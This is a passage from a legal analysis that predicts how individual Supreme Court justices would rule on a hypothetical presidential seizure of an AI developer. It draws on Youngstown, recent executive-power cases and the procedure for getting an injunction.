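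These positions are largely compatible, since Thomas could believe everything the President says about China and still require a law before the Secretary takes the company. In the test case, he would more likely than not vote against the order. That prediction assumes he would follow his theory against a President he has almost always supported, so it is less certain than one about Roberts or Barrett.

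### Alito's answers in 2006

Alito has no comparable theory of property or foreign affairs. At his confirmation hearing in January 2006, senators pressed him about presidential power because the Bush administration had been intercepting Americans' international calls without warrants. He called Jackson's categories a useful framework but did not claim they settled every case. He also said that a President, like everyone else, has to follow statutes unless they are unconstitutional.

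Senators also asked Alito about a 2000 speech in which he supported the unitary executive theory. He answered that the theory concerns who controls executive power, not how much of it exists. He said a President could have very narrow powers and still control everyone who exercises them. The AI company would use the same distinction to argue that *Slaughter* does not help the government. Alito was defending a theory he believed in, so his answer was more than an evasion, though nominees have every reason to sound moderate.

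Alito's vote in *Hamdan* a few months later fits what he had said. He joined most of Thomas's dissent but, without explaining why, did not join the section on the President's primary responsibility for security. His own dissent addressed a much narrower question, whether the commissions were "regularly constituted" courts under the Geneva Conventions.

In *Zivotofsky*, Alito joined dissents by Roberts and Scalia that defended Congress against the President. The essay *Historical Gloss, the Recognition Power, and Judicial Review* notes that Scalia seemed critical of residual powers, which only Thomas endorsed. Scalia in fact criticized the idea sharply, writing that Thomas's approach would produce "a presidency more reminiscent of George III than George Washington". Alito joined that opinion without reservation, so if he adopted the residual-power reading to uphold a seizure, he would have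 to explain why he had changed his position.

### How far would Alito trust this President?

Most of Alito's best-known votes against presidential claims came under Democratic presidents. Under Obama, he joined the *Zivotofsky* dissents and Scalia's opinion on recess appointments, and he later voted against Biden on student debt and vaccines. *Medellín*, under Bush, is the main exception. This pattern makes his older opinions a weaker guide to what he would do now, though it does not prove bias, because the legal questions differed.

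Alito has recently been more willing to defer to the executive than to endorse inherent presidential power. In the tariff case he wrote no opinion and joined only Kavanaugh's dissent, which relied on a statute for the President's power. In *Trump v. Illinois* his dissent, which Thomas joined, stressed the danger to federal officers and objected that the majority had relied on an argument the President's opponents had not properly raised. He took seriously the President's claimed power to protect federal personnel, but that power is much narrower than a power to seize a company.

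Alito was cautious again in *Cook*, where he complained in an opinion joined by Gorsuch that the Supreme Court had settled difficult questions on an undeveloped record. He would have decided only the two issues the trial judge had addressed, and he thought the President should win on both. Truman's lawyers made a similar argument in 1952, saying that the case was only at the preliminary injunction stage and was not ready for a constitutional ruling. Alito might well find that argument attractive, and it would let him vote for the government without approving the seizure.

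Alito's votes in property cases, by contrast, have favored owners. He wrote *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), which limited the payments a government may demand in return for a land-use permit. He also joined the majority in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. But these cases offer owners only limited support because they concern conditions and compensation, and in *Horne* nobody doubted that the government could take the raisins if it paid.

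A better guide is *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), which ended a pandemic ban on evictions. Thomas and Alito were in the 6–3 majority. The unsigned opinion required very clear language from Congress before an agency could exercise such power over private property. It also cited *Youngstown* to show that the government's belief that a national catastrophe was approaching could not substitute for authorization from Congress.

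The government would distinguish that case because it involved a health agency, a statute and no foreign rival. But the landlords kept their buildings and only temporarily lost the power to evict some tenants. It would be awkward for Alito to protect that interest from an emergency order and then let a President take a whole company. He is still the justice most likely to uphold the seizure, though on the facts of the test case he is about equally likely to vote for or against it.

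### How Vinson would have upheld it

If Alito wanted to uphold the order without giving Presidents unlimited power, he could borrow from Chief Justice Vinson's dissent in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (FindLaw). Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, tied Truman's action closely to laws that Congress had passed.

Vinson began with the war in Korea, where American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Since the fighting began, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid to allies, and it had also passed a law to hold down prices. The military program needed steel, so a strike would wreck it, while giving the companies the price increases they wanted would undermine the price controls. Vinson concluded that Truman had seized the mills to carry out both programs, as his duty to execute the laws required, even though neither program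 provided for seizure.

Vinson stressed that the seizure was temporary and compared it to a court order that keeps things as they are until judges can decide a case. Truman had promised to accept whatever Congress decided. Vinson thought the case was easier than *Midwest Oil*, the dispute over public oil land, because the President in that case had acted contrary to a statute and no statute prohibited the steel seizure. He also treated the seizure as an exercise of eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use, with compensation for the owners.

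Vinson read the history of seizures differently from Frankfurter. Lincoln had already taken over railroads and telegraph lines when Congress passed a law about such seizures in 1862. The law's sponsors said they were confirming a power the President already had, and Vinson accepted this. The sponsor of the 1943 seizure bill said something similar about Roosevelt. This is the best reply to the claim that Congress's seizure laws imply that Presidents lacked the power. Still, a law that confirms a power can also limit it, and the 1948 plant-seizure law sets conditions.

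The AI order fits Vinson's reasoning badly. He denied that Truman had acted "solely on the basis of his own notions of the public welfare", but the President in the test case comes close to doing that. Government lawyers could argue that programs Congress has funded, such as chip factories or the military's use of AI, depend on staying ahead of China. But that connection is much looser than the one between steel and ammunition, because no program of Congress would stop immediately if the company kept choosing its own customers.

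Vinson also wrote that nobody needed to consider the seizure of "a farm, a corner grocery store or even a single industrial plant". His argument rested on the shutdown of the whole basic steel industry, whereas an AI developer is one company with several competitors. But he did not apply this distinction consistently, because he also relied on Roosevelt's takeover of a single aircraft factory.

A bigger difference is that Truman wanted the mills to keep making steel, while the Secretary in the test case would decide which models the company trains next and who may use them. That would change the business before Congress could act, so it is hard to call it preserving the status quo.

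Alito would find an order easier to accept if it lasted only for a short, fixed term, a possibility Frankfurter left open. Under such an order, the Secretary would secure the weights and block any sale or transfer for 30 days, while the company's managers continued to serve its customers. The President would ask Congress for authority at once and promise compensation, and the order would respond to a specific threat, such as an imminent transfer of the model to a Chinese buyer. Alito, who has called himself a practical originalist, could uphold the order as a way to keep Congress's options open, without addressing a longer takeover.

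Thomas would have more trouble with it, because the government would take the property before Congress had passed any law. He would also dislike Vinson's praise for treating the Constitution as "a living document". To uphold the seizure, he would need the common-law exception for immediate danger, which would probably stop applying once the weights were safe.

Even for Alito, much would depend on whether the seizure continued if Congress did nothing. Truman's order had no end date, so the government kept the mills while Congress did nothing. If Congress had passed a bill to return them, Truman could have vetoed it, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of both houses. An AI order that continued until Congress objected would give the President the same advantage, whereas one that expired after 30 days would require him to win a vote in Congress to keep the company.

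## How would Gorsuch, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson approach it?

Gorsuch, Sotomayor, Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson all voted against the emergency tariffs. If all four sided with an AI company, it would need only one more vote, from Roberts, Kavanaugh or Barrett. But they disagree about much of the law. In the tariff case, Gorsuch accused the other three of quietly applying the major questions doctrine after years of attacking it. Kagan answered that he clearly wanted converts and she was not one. With no statute to interpret, that dispute would mostly not matter, and each would have to decide what power Article II alone gives a President.

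### Gorsuch and the business out of favor

Gorsuch's opinions are much better for the company than one would expect from his votes. He sided with the President in four of the five main recent cases on presidential power, more often than Roberts, Kavanaugh or Barrett did.

In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch agreed that the President may fire FTC commissioners and wrote a 16-page concurrence about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies power to write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law. Gorsuch suspected that it would not have given them so much power if it had expected Presidents to control them. He warned that one person now commands all of these powers, and that together they may be greater than the sum of their parts.

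Gorsuch gave the example of a business that the party in the White House dislikes. The business might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. But the Federal Trade Commission could then outlaw one of the business's long-standing practices, the workplace-safety agency could bring a case before its own judges, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could announce a new crime. Gorsuch also recalled that in 2025 the FCC's chairman, objecting to a late-night host's remarks, had told broadcasters they could act "the easy way or the hard way".

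Gorsuch wants courts to stop Congress from giving away its lawmaking power. That would not directly help a company facing an order that relies on no statute. But a justice who objects to a President using lawmaking power that Congress delegated has even more reason to object when Congress delegated none.

### What an eighteenth-century seizure has to do with it

Gorsuch's tariff concurrence bears on seizures as well as tariffs. To show that the major questions doctrine is old, he collected cases in which courts refused to find extraordinary powers in general language. In one, from 1786, officials of an English cutlers' company seized forks they considered badly made. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members, but the court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted a power to take their goods.

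In another, *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), a British Secretary of State had issued a warrant to seize the papers of an author he suspected of seditious libel. Lord Camden ruled that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive", and found no clear authority for it.

*Entick* fits the AI order better than the tariffs. No statute authorized the warrant, so the government relied on the practice of earlier secretaries and the needs of the state, and Camden rejected both arguments. Government lawyers defending the AI order would argue similarly from past seizures and the danger of China. The case was also famous in America before the Revolution, which matters to an originalist. But Gorsuch cited it only to illustrate his rule about clear authority, and he has not said how he would apply it to a power claimed directly under Article II.

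Gorsuch came closer to that question when he answered Thomas in the Supreme Court's tariff case. Thomas treats only some of Congress's powers as truly legislative. Gorsuch replied that Article I lists all of Congress's powers together as legislative, including the powers to regulate commerce, raise armies and spend money. A peacetime takeover of a company for national defense involves all three. His hypothetical example of an extraordinary delegation was a law letting the President borrow and spend as he liked in peacetime. A President who seized an AI developer would commit the Treasury to an enormous payment without even a law like that.

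### Gorsuch on fear and secrecy

Gorsuch (2023) described what he thinks emergencies do to governments in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, a case about pandemic orders that severely restricted immigration. When federal officials decided the orders were no longer needed, several states went to court to keep them, mainly because they feared a surge of migrants. In December 2022 the Supreme Court left the orders in place while it considered the states' request. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, because the Court was prolonging orders meant for one crisis to deal with another.

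After the orders ended, Gorsuch wrote a longer statement on his own. He suggested that the pandemic had brought "the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the peacetime history of this country". He warned that frightened people will give up the requirement that legislatures make the laws and "accept rule by decree". He thought decisions by a few people might be efficient and popular but were rarely as wise as those reached through open debate.

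Law professor Stephen Vladeck saw the statement mainly as an attack on public health policy, according to the ABA Journal's *Gorsuch's Title 42 statement is ‘a remarkable jeremiad against COVID mitigation policies’*. It is fair not to read too much into the statement, since nearly all of its examples come from the pandemic, none involves a foreign rival, and it was not a ruling. Gorsuch also accepted that quick executive action "is sometimes necessary and appropriate". He objected mainly to emergency rule that continues indefinitely, so he would probably be more patient with a week-long seizure than with one that had no end date.

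Gorsuch had already refused to defer to a security claim in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two CIA contractors to testify about his torture at a secret site in Poland. The government claimed that confirming the site's location would reveal a state secret, although a former Polish president had publicly acknowledged it. The Court dismissed the prisoner's request, and Gorsuch dissented, joined by Sotomayor. He thought judges should not pretend not to know what any citizen could know, and he suspected that the government mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment. He would not have let officials withhold evidence just by saying its release was dangerous.

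### Why did he vote for the President on the National Guard?

Gorsuch joined the majority in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the travel ban case, without writing separately. The decision relied on a very broad statute about admitting foreigners, so his vote is weak evidence of how he would rule if a President acted without a statute.

Gorsuch's dissent in *Trump v. Illinois* is more troubling for the company. He objected that the parties had not properly raised the majority's argument that "regular forces" in the National Guard law means the regular military. He also did not want to settle serious questions about soldiers and domestic law enforcement at an early, hurried stage of the case. He would have decided only the arguments the parties had preserved, and on those he thought sworn statements from federal law enforcement officials were enough for the government.

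He gave the government's sworn claims much less weight in *Zubaydah*, but the claims served a different purpose there. The Guard statute made the President's power depend partly on conditions in Chicago, which the officials described. In *Zubaydah*, the government was using an official's statement to keep evidence out of court. In the test case, officials could describe China's progress accurately without identifying a source of power to take the company.

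Given Gorsuch's Illinois dissent, the company should make its *Youngstown* argument in its first filing and maintain it throughout the case. Otherwise, he might vote for the government on an interim order without deciding whether the seizure was lawful.

Government lawyers would also quote Gorsuch's tariff concurrence. He wrote that the major questions doctrine does not apply when a President uses only his own Article II powers, and that a President "may even enjoy some 'residual' powers" in foreign affairs under the Vesting Clause. He cited Prakash and Ramsey for that possibility and Bradley and Flaherty against it, so he acknowledged only that the residual-power reading might be right.

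In the same opinion, Gorsuch rejected Kavanaugh's broader exception for foreign affairs. As he understood it, the exception would apply when a President used a power to influence other countries. He objected that pandemics and climate change also cross borders, so the exception could undo earlier decisions. He asked instead whether the Constitution gave the President an independent power over the subject. Under that test, mentioning China in an order's preamble would not be enough to make the order foreign policy.

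Gorsuch would very likely vote for the company. A shooting war could change that, because he noted a "healthy debate" about the President's war powers and did not take a side. In peacetime, the company's risk is that he might be drawn into a procedural dispute before reaching the main question.

### Kagan on control that Congress can take back

Kagan might seem the government's best prospect among the three Democratic appointees because she has defended strong presidential control of the executive branch. She worked in President Bill Clinton's White House and described its methods in an article, *Presidential Administration* (2001). Clinton often ordered agencies to write particular rules and then presented the results as his own policy. Kagan thought this could make government more energetic and easier for voters to hold responsible.

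But Kagan did not base the President's control over agencies on the unitary executive theory. When Congress gives a power to a cabinet secretary, she argued, courts should normally assume that the President may tell the secretary how to use it. Congress can say otherwise, and she would not make the same assumption about independent agencies. The President's control therefore comes largely from how courts read statutes. In the test case, the President could tell the Secretary of Commerce how to use the Secretary's existing legal powers, but could not create new ones by order.

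In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch cited Kagan's article to support his view that neutral government by experts had come to seem a bit "quaint". Kagan still joined Sotomayor's dissent, as her article suggests she would. She can favor presidential control as a policy and still think Congress may limit it.

Kagan's opinion in the tariff case shows how she would test a claim under IEEPA. The relevant provision lists nine verbs and 11 objects, so it authorizes 99 combinations, such as blocking a transfer or regulating an import. Kagan found that, leaving aside regulating imports, none of the other 98 involved raising revenue, so a power to impose tariffs looked badly out of place. A government lawyer could reply, correctly on this narrow point, that taking control of property fits the list better than taxation does, since the list includes "compel" and "transfer".

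Another of Kagan's reasons would hurt the government's case more. She pointed out that an unlimited tariff power under IEEPA would make the limits in Congress's other tariff laws useless. An unlimited power to take over companies would likewise make the conditions in the plant-seizure law useless.

Kagan may be more willing than Sotomayor to credit the government's evidence about China. She accepted that the location in *Zubaydah* was secret, though she objected to ending the case. As solicitor general, she defended the ban on aid to terrorist groups that Roberts later upheld in *Humanitarian Law Project*. In the travel ban case, she joined Justice Breyer's cautious dissent, which would have sent the case back to find out whether officials were granting the promised exceptions. Her record suggests she is less likely than Sotomayor to accuse a President of bad faith, but it gives little reason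 to expect that she would let him act without Congress.

### Sotomayor on motive and duty

Sotomayor was much harder on the government in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Her dissent, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, set out Trump's statements about Muslims and concluded that a reasonable observer would see hostility to Islam as the main reason for the travel ban. The government relied on a worldwide review of how countries vet travelers, but she doubted that the resulting report, which ran to only 17 pages, explained the policy. She said the majority's deference resembled the Court's reasoning in *Korematsu*, the wartime case about Japanese Americans.

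Sotomayor would pay close attention if a President had spent months attacking an AI company before seizing it. But a motive argument would not work against a President who had always praised the company and sincerely feared China. Her opinion in *Slaughter* is more useful because it concerns power rather than motive.

In that dissent, Sotomayor read the Take Care Clause, which requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed, as a duty, not a grant of power. She cited research suggesting that "faithful execution" came from English legal language that limited officials' power. She would probably reject Vinson's use of that duty to defend the steel seizure, since she accused the *Slaughter* majority of turning it into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". She also stressed that the framers gave Congress many of the English Crown's powers.

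A government lawyer could find some help in the dissent. A footnote says that courts could still protect the President if Congress stopped him from carrying out his own functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs". Sotomayor also criticized the majority for immodesty and said that the Constitution leaves decisions to others when it is silent. The lawyer could argue that the Constitution is silent about emergency seizures, so judges should not interfere with this one. But Sotomayor was asking the Court to respect arrangements that Congress and Presidents had made together, and the AI order would bypass Congress.

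Sotomayor does not automatically vote against Trump. In July 2025, with only Jackson dissenting, she agreed to let his administration keep planning large layoffs. Her reasons were that the order told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and that the Court did not yet have the plans. That wording would carry less weight with her if an order had already sent officials into a company's offices.

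### Jackson on kings and committee reports

Jackson's best-known ruling as a trial judge is *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn* (2019), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A House committee had subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, during its investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible obstruction of justice. Trump told him not to appear. The Justice Department argued that courts could not hear the dispute, that the committee could not sue, and that close presidential aides never have to testify to Congress if the President objects.

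Jackson rejected all three arguments in a 120-page opinion. She wrote that "Presidents are not kings" and that a President cannot excuse an aide from doing what the law requires. Brookings' *House Judiciary Committee v. McGahn* describes the opinion as more about executive power and a weak Congress than about executive privilege.

In the McGahn case, the government suggested that McGahn's work on national security strengthened his claim to immunity. Jackson answered that he could withhold privileged information question by question, so the sensitivity of his work did not justify refusing to appear. In the same way, the government could protect secret evidence about Chinese AI in court without putting the whole seizure beyond review.

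Jackson was also unimpressed by decades of opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In her view, the office had sustained a legal fiction "through the force of sheer repetition", and compromises between Congress and Presidents had kept it from being tested. If the office defended the AI order, she would expect it to cite more than its own earlier opinions.

Jackson's ruling is weaker evidence than its language suggests. She closely followed a 2008 decision by Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, who had reached the same conclusion about another White House counsel. She was also enforcing a demand from part of Congress, while the company would be asserting its own rights and might have no congressional support. The dispute continued in the appeals court until 2021, when McGahn testified behind closed doors under an agreement between the House and the Biden administration.

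In the tariff case, Jackson wrote separately to argue that judges should use committee reports, which most of her colleagues distrust, as evidence of what Congress intended instead of guessing. Reports from 1941 and 1977 described the words later used for tariffs as a way to control or freeze foreign property. In a footnote, she also noted that Congress left the older law's power to take title to property out of IEEPA, which is one of the company's best answers to a claim under that statute.

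Her method would also make the 1947 vote against emergency seizures more useful. Kavanaugh might discount a failed amendment, but Jackson would be more likely to ask why Congress rejected it. However, the same method could help the government, which would search early Cold War committee reports for sweeping descriptions of what Presidents would need in an emergency.

### What could move the three Democratic appointees?

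A plausible statute would be the president's most likely way to win the votes of Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. Gorsuch complained in his tariff concurrence that Democratic appointees had read several broad laws generously when agencies claimed large powers. In each case, the agency was acting under President Biden or defending authority his administration wanted.

| Case | Words in the law | What the dissenters would have allowed | Dissenters still on the Court |
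|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A nationwide pause on many evictions | Sotomayor, Kagan |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers | Sotomayor, Kagan |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Rules moving power generation away from coal | Sotomayor, Kagan |
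| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" student-loan rules | Canceling $430 billion of debt | Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson |

The DPA's power to allocate "facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary is at least as broad as some of these phrases. Congress wrote it for national defense and gave it to the President personally. Kagan insists that her method favors officials under some statutes and not others, and her tariff opinion explains the difference in detail. A skeptic could still wonder whether she would have written that opinion the same way about a President she trusted.

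That suspicion is harder to apply to the test case, because every generous reading in the table started from an act of Congress. Sotomayor and Kagan supported the executive branch against Congress in the Jerusalem passport case, when Barack Obama was President, but that case concerned recognizing foreign governments. They also joined the unanimous judgment against Obama's recess appointments. If a Democratic President seized a developer for ignoring urgent safety warnings, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson might sympathize more with the goal, but they would still have to explain how Article II allowed the seizure after signing Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter*.

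A catastrophe would put more pressure on these justices than a change in the president's party. Suppose an AI model had helped terrorists kill thousands of people, and its developer refused to shut it down. In the vaccine and eviction cases, Sotomayor and Kagan took the scale of the crisis seriously when they interpreted emergency laws. They would be reluctant to order officials to return the seized servers that night. But stopping a dangerous model for a few days is a much narrower action than running the company indefinitely, and Congress could meet while the model was off.

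Even if the President relied on the DPA, Kagan would have to address the separate requisition power that Congress let expire, and Jackson would want to know why Congress let it expire. Both would probably reject a complete takeover. If the President ordered the company to give defense work priority at its data centers, all three Democratic appointees might find the DPA broad enough, while Gorsuch might demand clearer language from Congress.

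## Could the Court avoid the question or act too late?

Most of the justices would probably vote against the seizure if they had to decide whether it was lawful. But the company would also need a court to hear the case and to stop the Secretary before he did lasting damage. Truman lost on the law in both the trial court and the Supreme Court, yet his government held the steel mills for 55 days.

### How the steel companies got to court

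Within half an hour of Truman's speech announcing the seizure, steel company lawyers were at a federal judge's home in Washington asking for a temporary restraining order, which freezes a dispute for a few days until a judge can hold a proper hearing. The next day, April 9, Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused. He thought the companies could sue for damages later, and he was reluctant to block what was really the President's own act.

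The companies then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would bind Sawyer until the case ended. Judge David Pine heard them in late April. A Justice Department lawyer told him that only elections and impeachment limited the President's power, which did not help the government's case. On April 30, day 22, Pine barred Sawyer from "continuing the seizure and possession of the plants", in FindLaw's text.

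The appeals court suspended Pine's injunction the same day, by one vote. On May 3 the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to rule. It left the injunction suspended but barred Sawyer from changing wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. The companies had feared that the government would impose a raise they would find very hard to take back. The Court ruled on June 2, so the government kept the mills for 33 days after a judge found the seizure unlawful.

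Recent disputes over presidential power have mostly taken much longer.

| Dispute | Time from the President's action to the Supreme Court's opinion | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mills (1952) | 55 days | The government kept the mills |
| Emergency tariffs (2025–26) | About a year | The government kept collecting the money |
| Firing of Rebecca Slaughter (2025–26) | 15 months | She was out of office for most of it |
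| Firing of Lisa Cook (2025–26) | 10 months | She stayed in office |

The Court can still act quickly. In the TikTok case, it agreed on December 18, 2024, to hear the challenge and ruled 30 days later, because the ban was about to take effect. The seizure of a leading AI developer would be at least as urgent.

### Suing the Secretary today

The AI company would sue the Secretary of Commerce, as the steel companies did, because courts avoid giving orders to a President directly. It could file in Washington or near its own headquarters. A San Francisco company would probably choose the Northern District of California, because Anthropic won there in August and lost in Washington in September.

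The company would mainly argue that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the Secretary any authority. It would also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agencies, and for loss of property without due process. It would ask for a restraining order that day, then a preliminary injunction.

The company's request for a court order needs more detail than the steel companies' request in 1952. Getting its servers back would be of limited use if officials had already copied the model weights. The company should therefore ask the judge to forbid copying, retraining and outside access, and to make the government record everyone who handles the files. Its directors and large shareholders should also join the suit. Truman left the steel executives in their jobs, but a Secretary who runs the whole company might tell its lawyers to drop the case.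 A judge would probably not allow that, since the Secretary's right to give that instruction is in dispute, but arguing about it would take days.

The timing of the suit matters too. In *Trump v. California* (2026), states challenged an executive order on elections before agencies carried it out. On August 24 the Supreme Court suspended an injunction against the order. It reasoned that the order was an internal directive that required nothing of the states, and that any harm depended on what officials "might" do later. The Court considered the result unpredictable partly because the order told officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

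A government lawyer could copy that drafting. If the President told the Secretary to "take appropriate steps, consistent with applicable law" to secure American AI, a developer that sued the same morning might lose because nothing had happened to it yet. By the time the government acted against the developer, the Secretary might have the weights. But if the order were as specific as Truman's, which listed the companies and directed Sawyer to take possession, a judge could reasonably find the harm imminent as soon as the President signed it.

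### Claiming no authority or exceeding it

The Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which Judge Lin cited in rejecting Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim, is the precedent most likely to complicate the company's case. It concerned the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Secretary and an independent commission recommended bases to close, and the President had to accept or reject the commission's whole list. Opponents said that officials had skipped required steps, including public hearings. The Court held that they could not sue under the APA, because the recommendations had no direct effect until the President approved them and the APA does not cover the President. They could not bring a constitutional claim either, because they argued only that the President had exceeded his authority under a statute.

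In the test case, the company avoids most of this because it claims, like the steel companies, that the President had no authority at all. The Secretary's own order also puts officials in the company's offices, whereas the shipyard recommendations had no effect until the President acted.

If the government cites a statute such as the DPA, it could argue that the dispute is an ordinary disagreement about that statute and that no constitutional question remains. A D.C. Circuit panel used *Dalton* in much this way in August 2025 against groups suing over frozen foreign aid. The first version of its opinion also blocked their APA claims, but the court amended it two weeks later, according to Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*. The government could go further and quote *Dalton* for the rule that judges do not review how a President uses discretion that Congress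 gave him.

That rule applies only if the statute gives the President the discretion. The Court decided the tariff case by asking whether IEEPA covered tariffs, and it would likewise ask whether the DPA covers seizures. *Dalton* is therefore more likely to delay the company's case than to defeat it.

The company should also avoid relying only on a claim that the Secretary exceeded his statutory powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court refused to let Texas and a landowner challenge a license for storing nuclear waste. Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, explained that people without an ordinary right to sue must show that an agency violated a specific statutory prohibition. He compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. This test, like Thomas's similar one in *Cook*, should not apply to a claim based directly on the Constitution,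 but a judge who wanted to avoid the main question could try to use it.

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) would be little obstacle to an AI company suing to get its own property back. The Court held, 6–3, that federal judges lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who have not sued, but the company would not need one. If the seizure order also covered a cloud provider's data centers, that provider might have to bring its own case.

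### Who holds the company while the case is pending?

Suppose a judge in California orders the Secretary out within a week. The government would ask the appeals court to suspend the injunction and, if that failed, ask the Supreme Court. This administration has asked the Supreme Court for such relief more often than any earlier one. Walker (2026), in *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*, counted 41 applications by September 28, 2026, matching the total for Trump's whole first term. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years.

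The government has usually won on the Supreme Court's emergency docket, though its success rate depends on the count. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that 21 of 27 orders favored the administration in the year to January 2026. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) put the rate at 80 percent in March. SCOTUSblog has it at 67 percent, compared with 31 percent under Biden. The most recent figure is lower, with Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications* showing 6 grants in 12 rulings on federal applications over the twelve months to October 2026. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices refused the government an injunction against California on November 2.

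These counts use different definitions, so the apparent decline may not be real. They also overstate how often the justices agree with the President. The government chooses which defeats to take to the Court, and Bloomberg Law left out cases like Cook's, in which the justices postponed a decision and she kept her job.

The subjects of the cases are a better guide than the percentages. Most of the government's wins on the Executive Functions list concern its own employees, its own money or immigration. The Court let the President remove agency officials, lay off staff and cancel grants while lawsuits continued. It refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Illinois. No case on the list involves the government taking over a private business.

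*A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025) may be the most encouraging of the government's losses. Officials were preparing to deport Venezuelan men from Texas under an eighteenth-century wartime law. Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, the Court ordered them to stop, and it extended the order in May over dissents by Alito and Thomas. The Court gave weight to the government's statement in another case that it could not bring back a man it had deported by mistake. A company that could show that its harm would also be irreversible would have a good argument for an order the same night. The comparison is limited, though, because deportation to a foreign prison is a much graver harm than losing trade secrets.

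A foreign aid case from September 2025 suggests the opposite. A judge had ordered the government to commit $4 billion that Congress had appropriated and that would expire on September 30. The Supreme Court suspended the order on September 26. It said this was not a final ruling on the merits, but the suspension had nearly the same effect for the groups expecting the money.

The Court also does not always explain its rulings. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 133 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications last term, including 21 grants. Five years earlier, a typical term had about 70 rulings and eight to ten grants. On September 29 the justices let the administration resume deporting people to countries other than their own, gave no reasons, and scheduled argument for December. A similar order in the AI case would leave the Secretary in charge for at least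 ten weeks without any justice endorsing the seizure.

To get such an order, the government would have to show that it would probably win its appeal and that the injunction was doing it irreparable harm. Irreparable harm has become easier to show. In the elections case, the Supreme Court found such harm because an injunction interfered with the executive branch. The government did not have to prove that the President's order was lawful, only that the trial judge had probably been wrong to hear the case. But the Court also stressed that suspending the injunction would not concretely hurt the states, whereas a company with federal officials occupying its offices would clearly be hurt.

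If the lower courts sided with the government instead, the company would have to ask the justices for an injunction. According to Supreme Court Report, the Court and individual justices granted only 20 of 292 applications of all kinds over twelve months. The trial judge's first ruling therefore matters a great deal, because the losing side may have to ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

### Can the government seize now and pay later?

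The government's best argument against an injunction is the one Judge Holtzoff accepted in 1952, that the owner should hand over the property and sue for money later. Judges usually grant an injunction only when money cannot repair the harm, and the company can seek payment for its servers in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States.

Government lawyers could cite Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) to argue against an injunction blocking a seizure. A Pennsylvania township had required Rose Mary Knick to let the public visit a small graveyard on her farm. Roberts, writing for five justices, held that an owner may go to federal court as soon as the government takes property without paying. But he reassured governments that judges would not normally block a taking, because an owner who can get compensation afterward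 doesn't need an injunction.

That reassurance applies only if the taking is lawful. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about trade secrets in pesticide data, the Court stated the rule against injunctions for a taking "duly authorized by law". The AI company says no law authorized this one. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), a unanimous Court said that if a government action is impermissible for some other reason, "No amount of compensation can authorize such action", so an offer to pay would not give the President a power he lacks.

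The company also might not get the money. Black pointed out in the steel case that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners can recover for property that officials take unlawfully. In one of them, from 1920, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the United States owes compensation only if Congress, or an official Congress empowered, authorized the taking. The government would be telling the company to rely on a payment that government lawyers might later oppose.

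Government lawyers can cite a more recent decision, from 2024, in which the appeals court that reviews these money claims let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, even though the Supreme Court had found that no statute authorized the ban. But the appeals court relied on health officials' good-faith effort to carry out an act of Congress, while the Secretary in the test case is carrying out only the President's order.

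Justice Douglas treated even a temporary seizure as a taking, and only Congress can provide the money to pay for one. He concluded that the branch with the power to pay "is the only one able to authorize a seizure", although Congress could approve one afterward. A President who could authorize a seizure alone could run up a debt that Congress had to honor.

Douglas's argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 1952. In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for paying court judgments against the United States, so the Treasury no longer needs a new vote for each one. But a law that provides for paying judgments does not authorize the president to incur them. A justice could adopt Douglas's reasoning after accounting for the Fund, but none of the current nine has done so in a case like this.

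The government could also argue that the AI company's claim is about money and so belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. In two 2025 orders on canceled federal grants, the justices decided that researchers and schools seeking their grant money probably belonged in that court. Barrett cast the deciding vote in the second order, in August, and split the dispute between two courts. The government's argument seems wrong because the company wants its property back, and the Court of Federal Claims can award only money.

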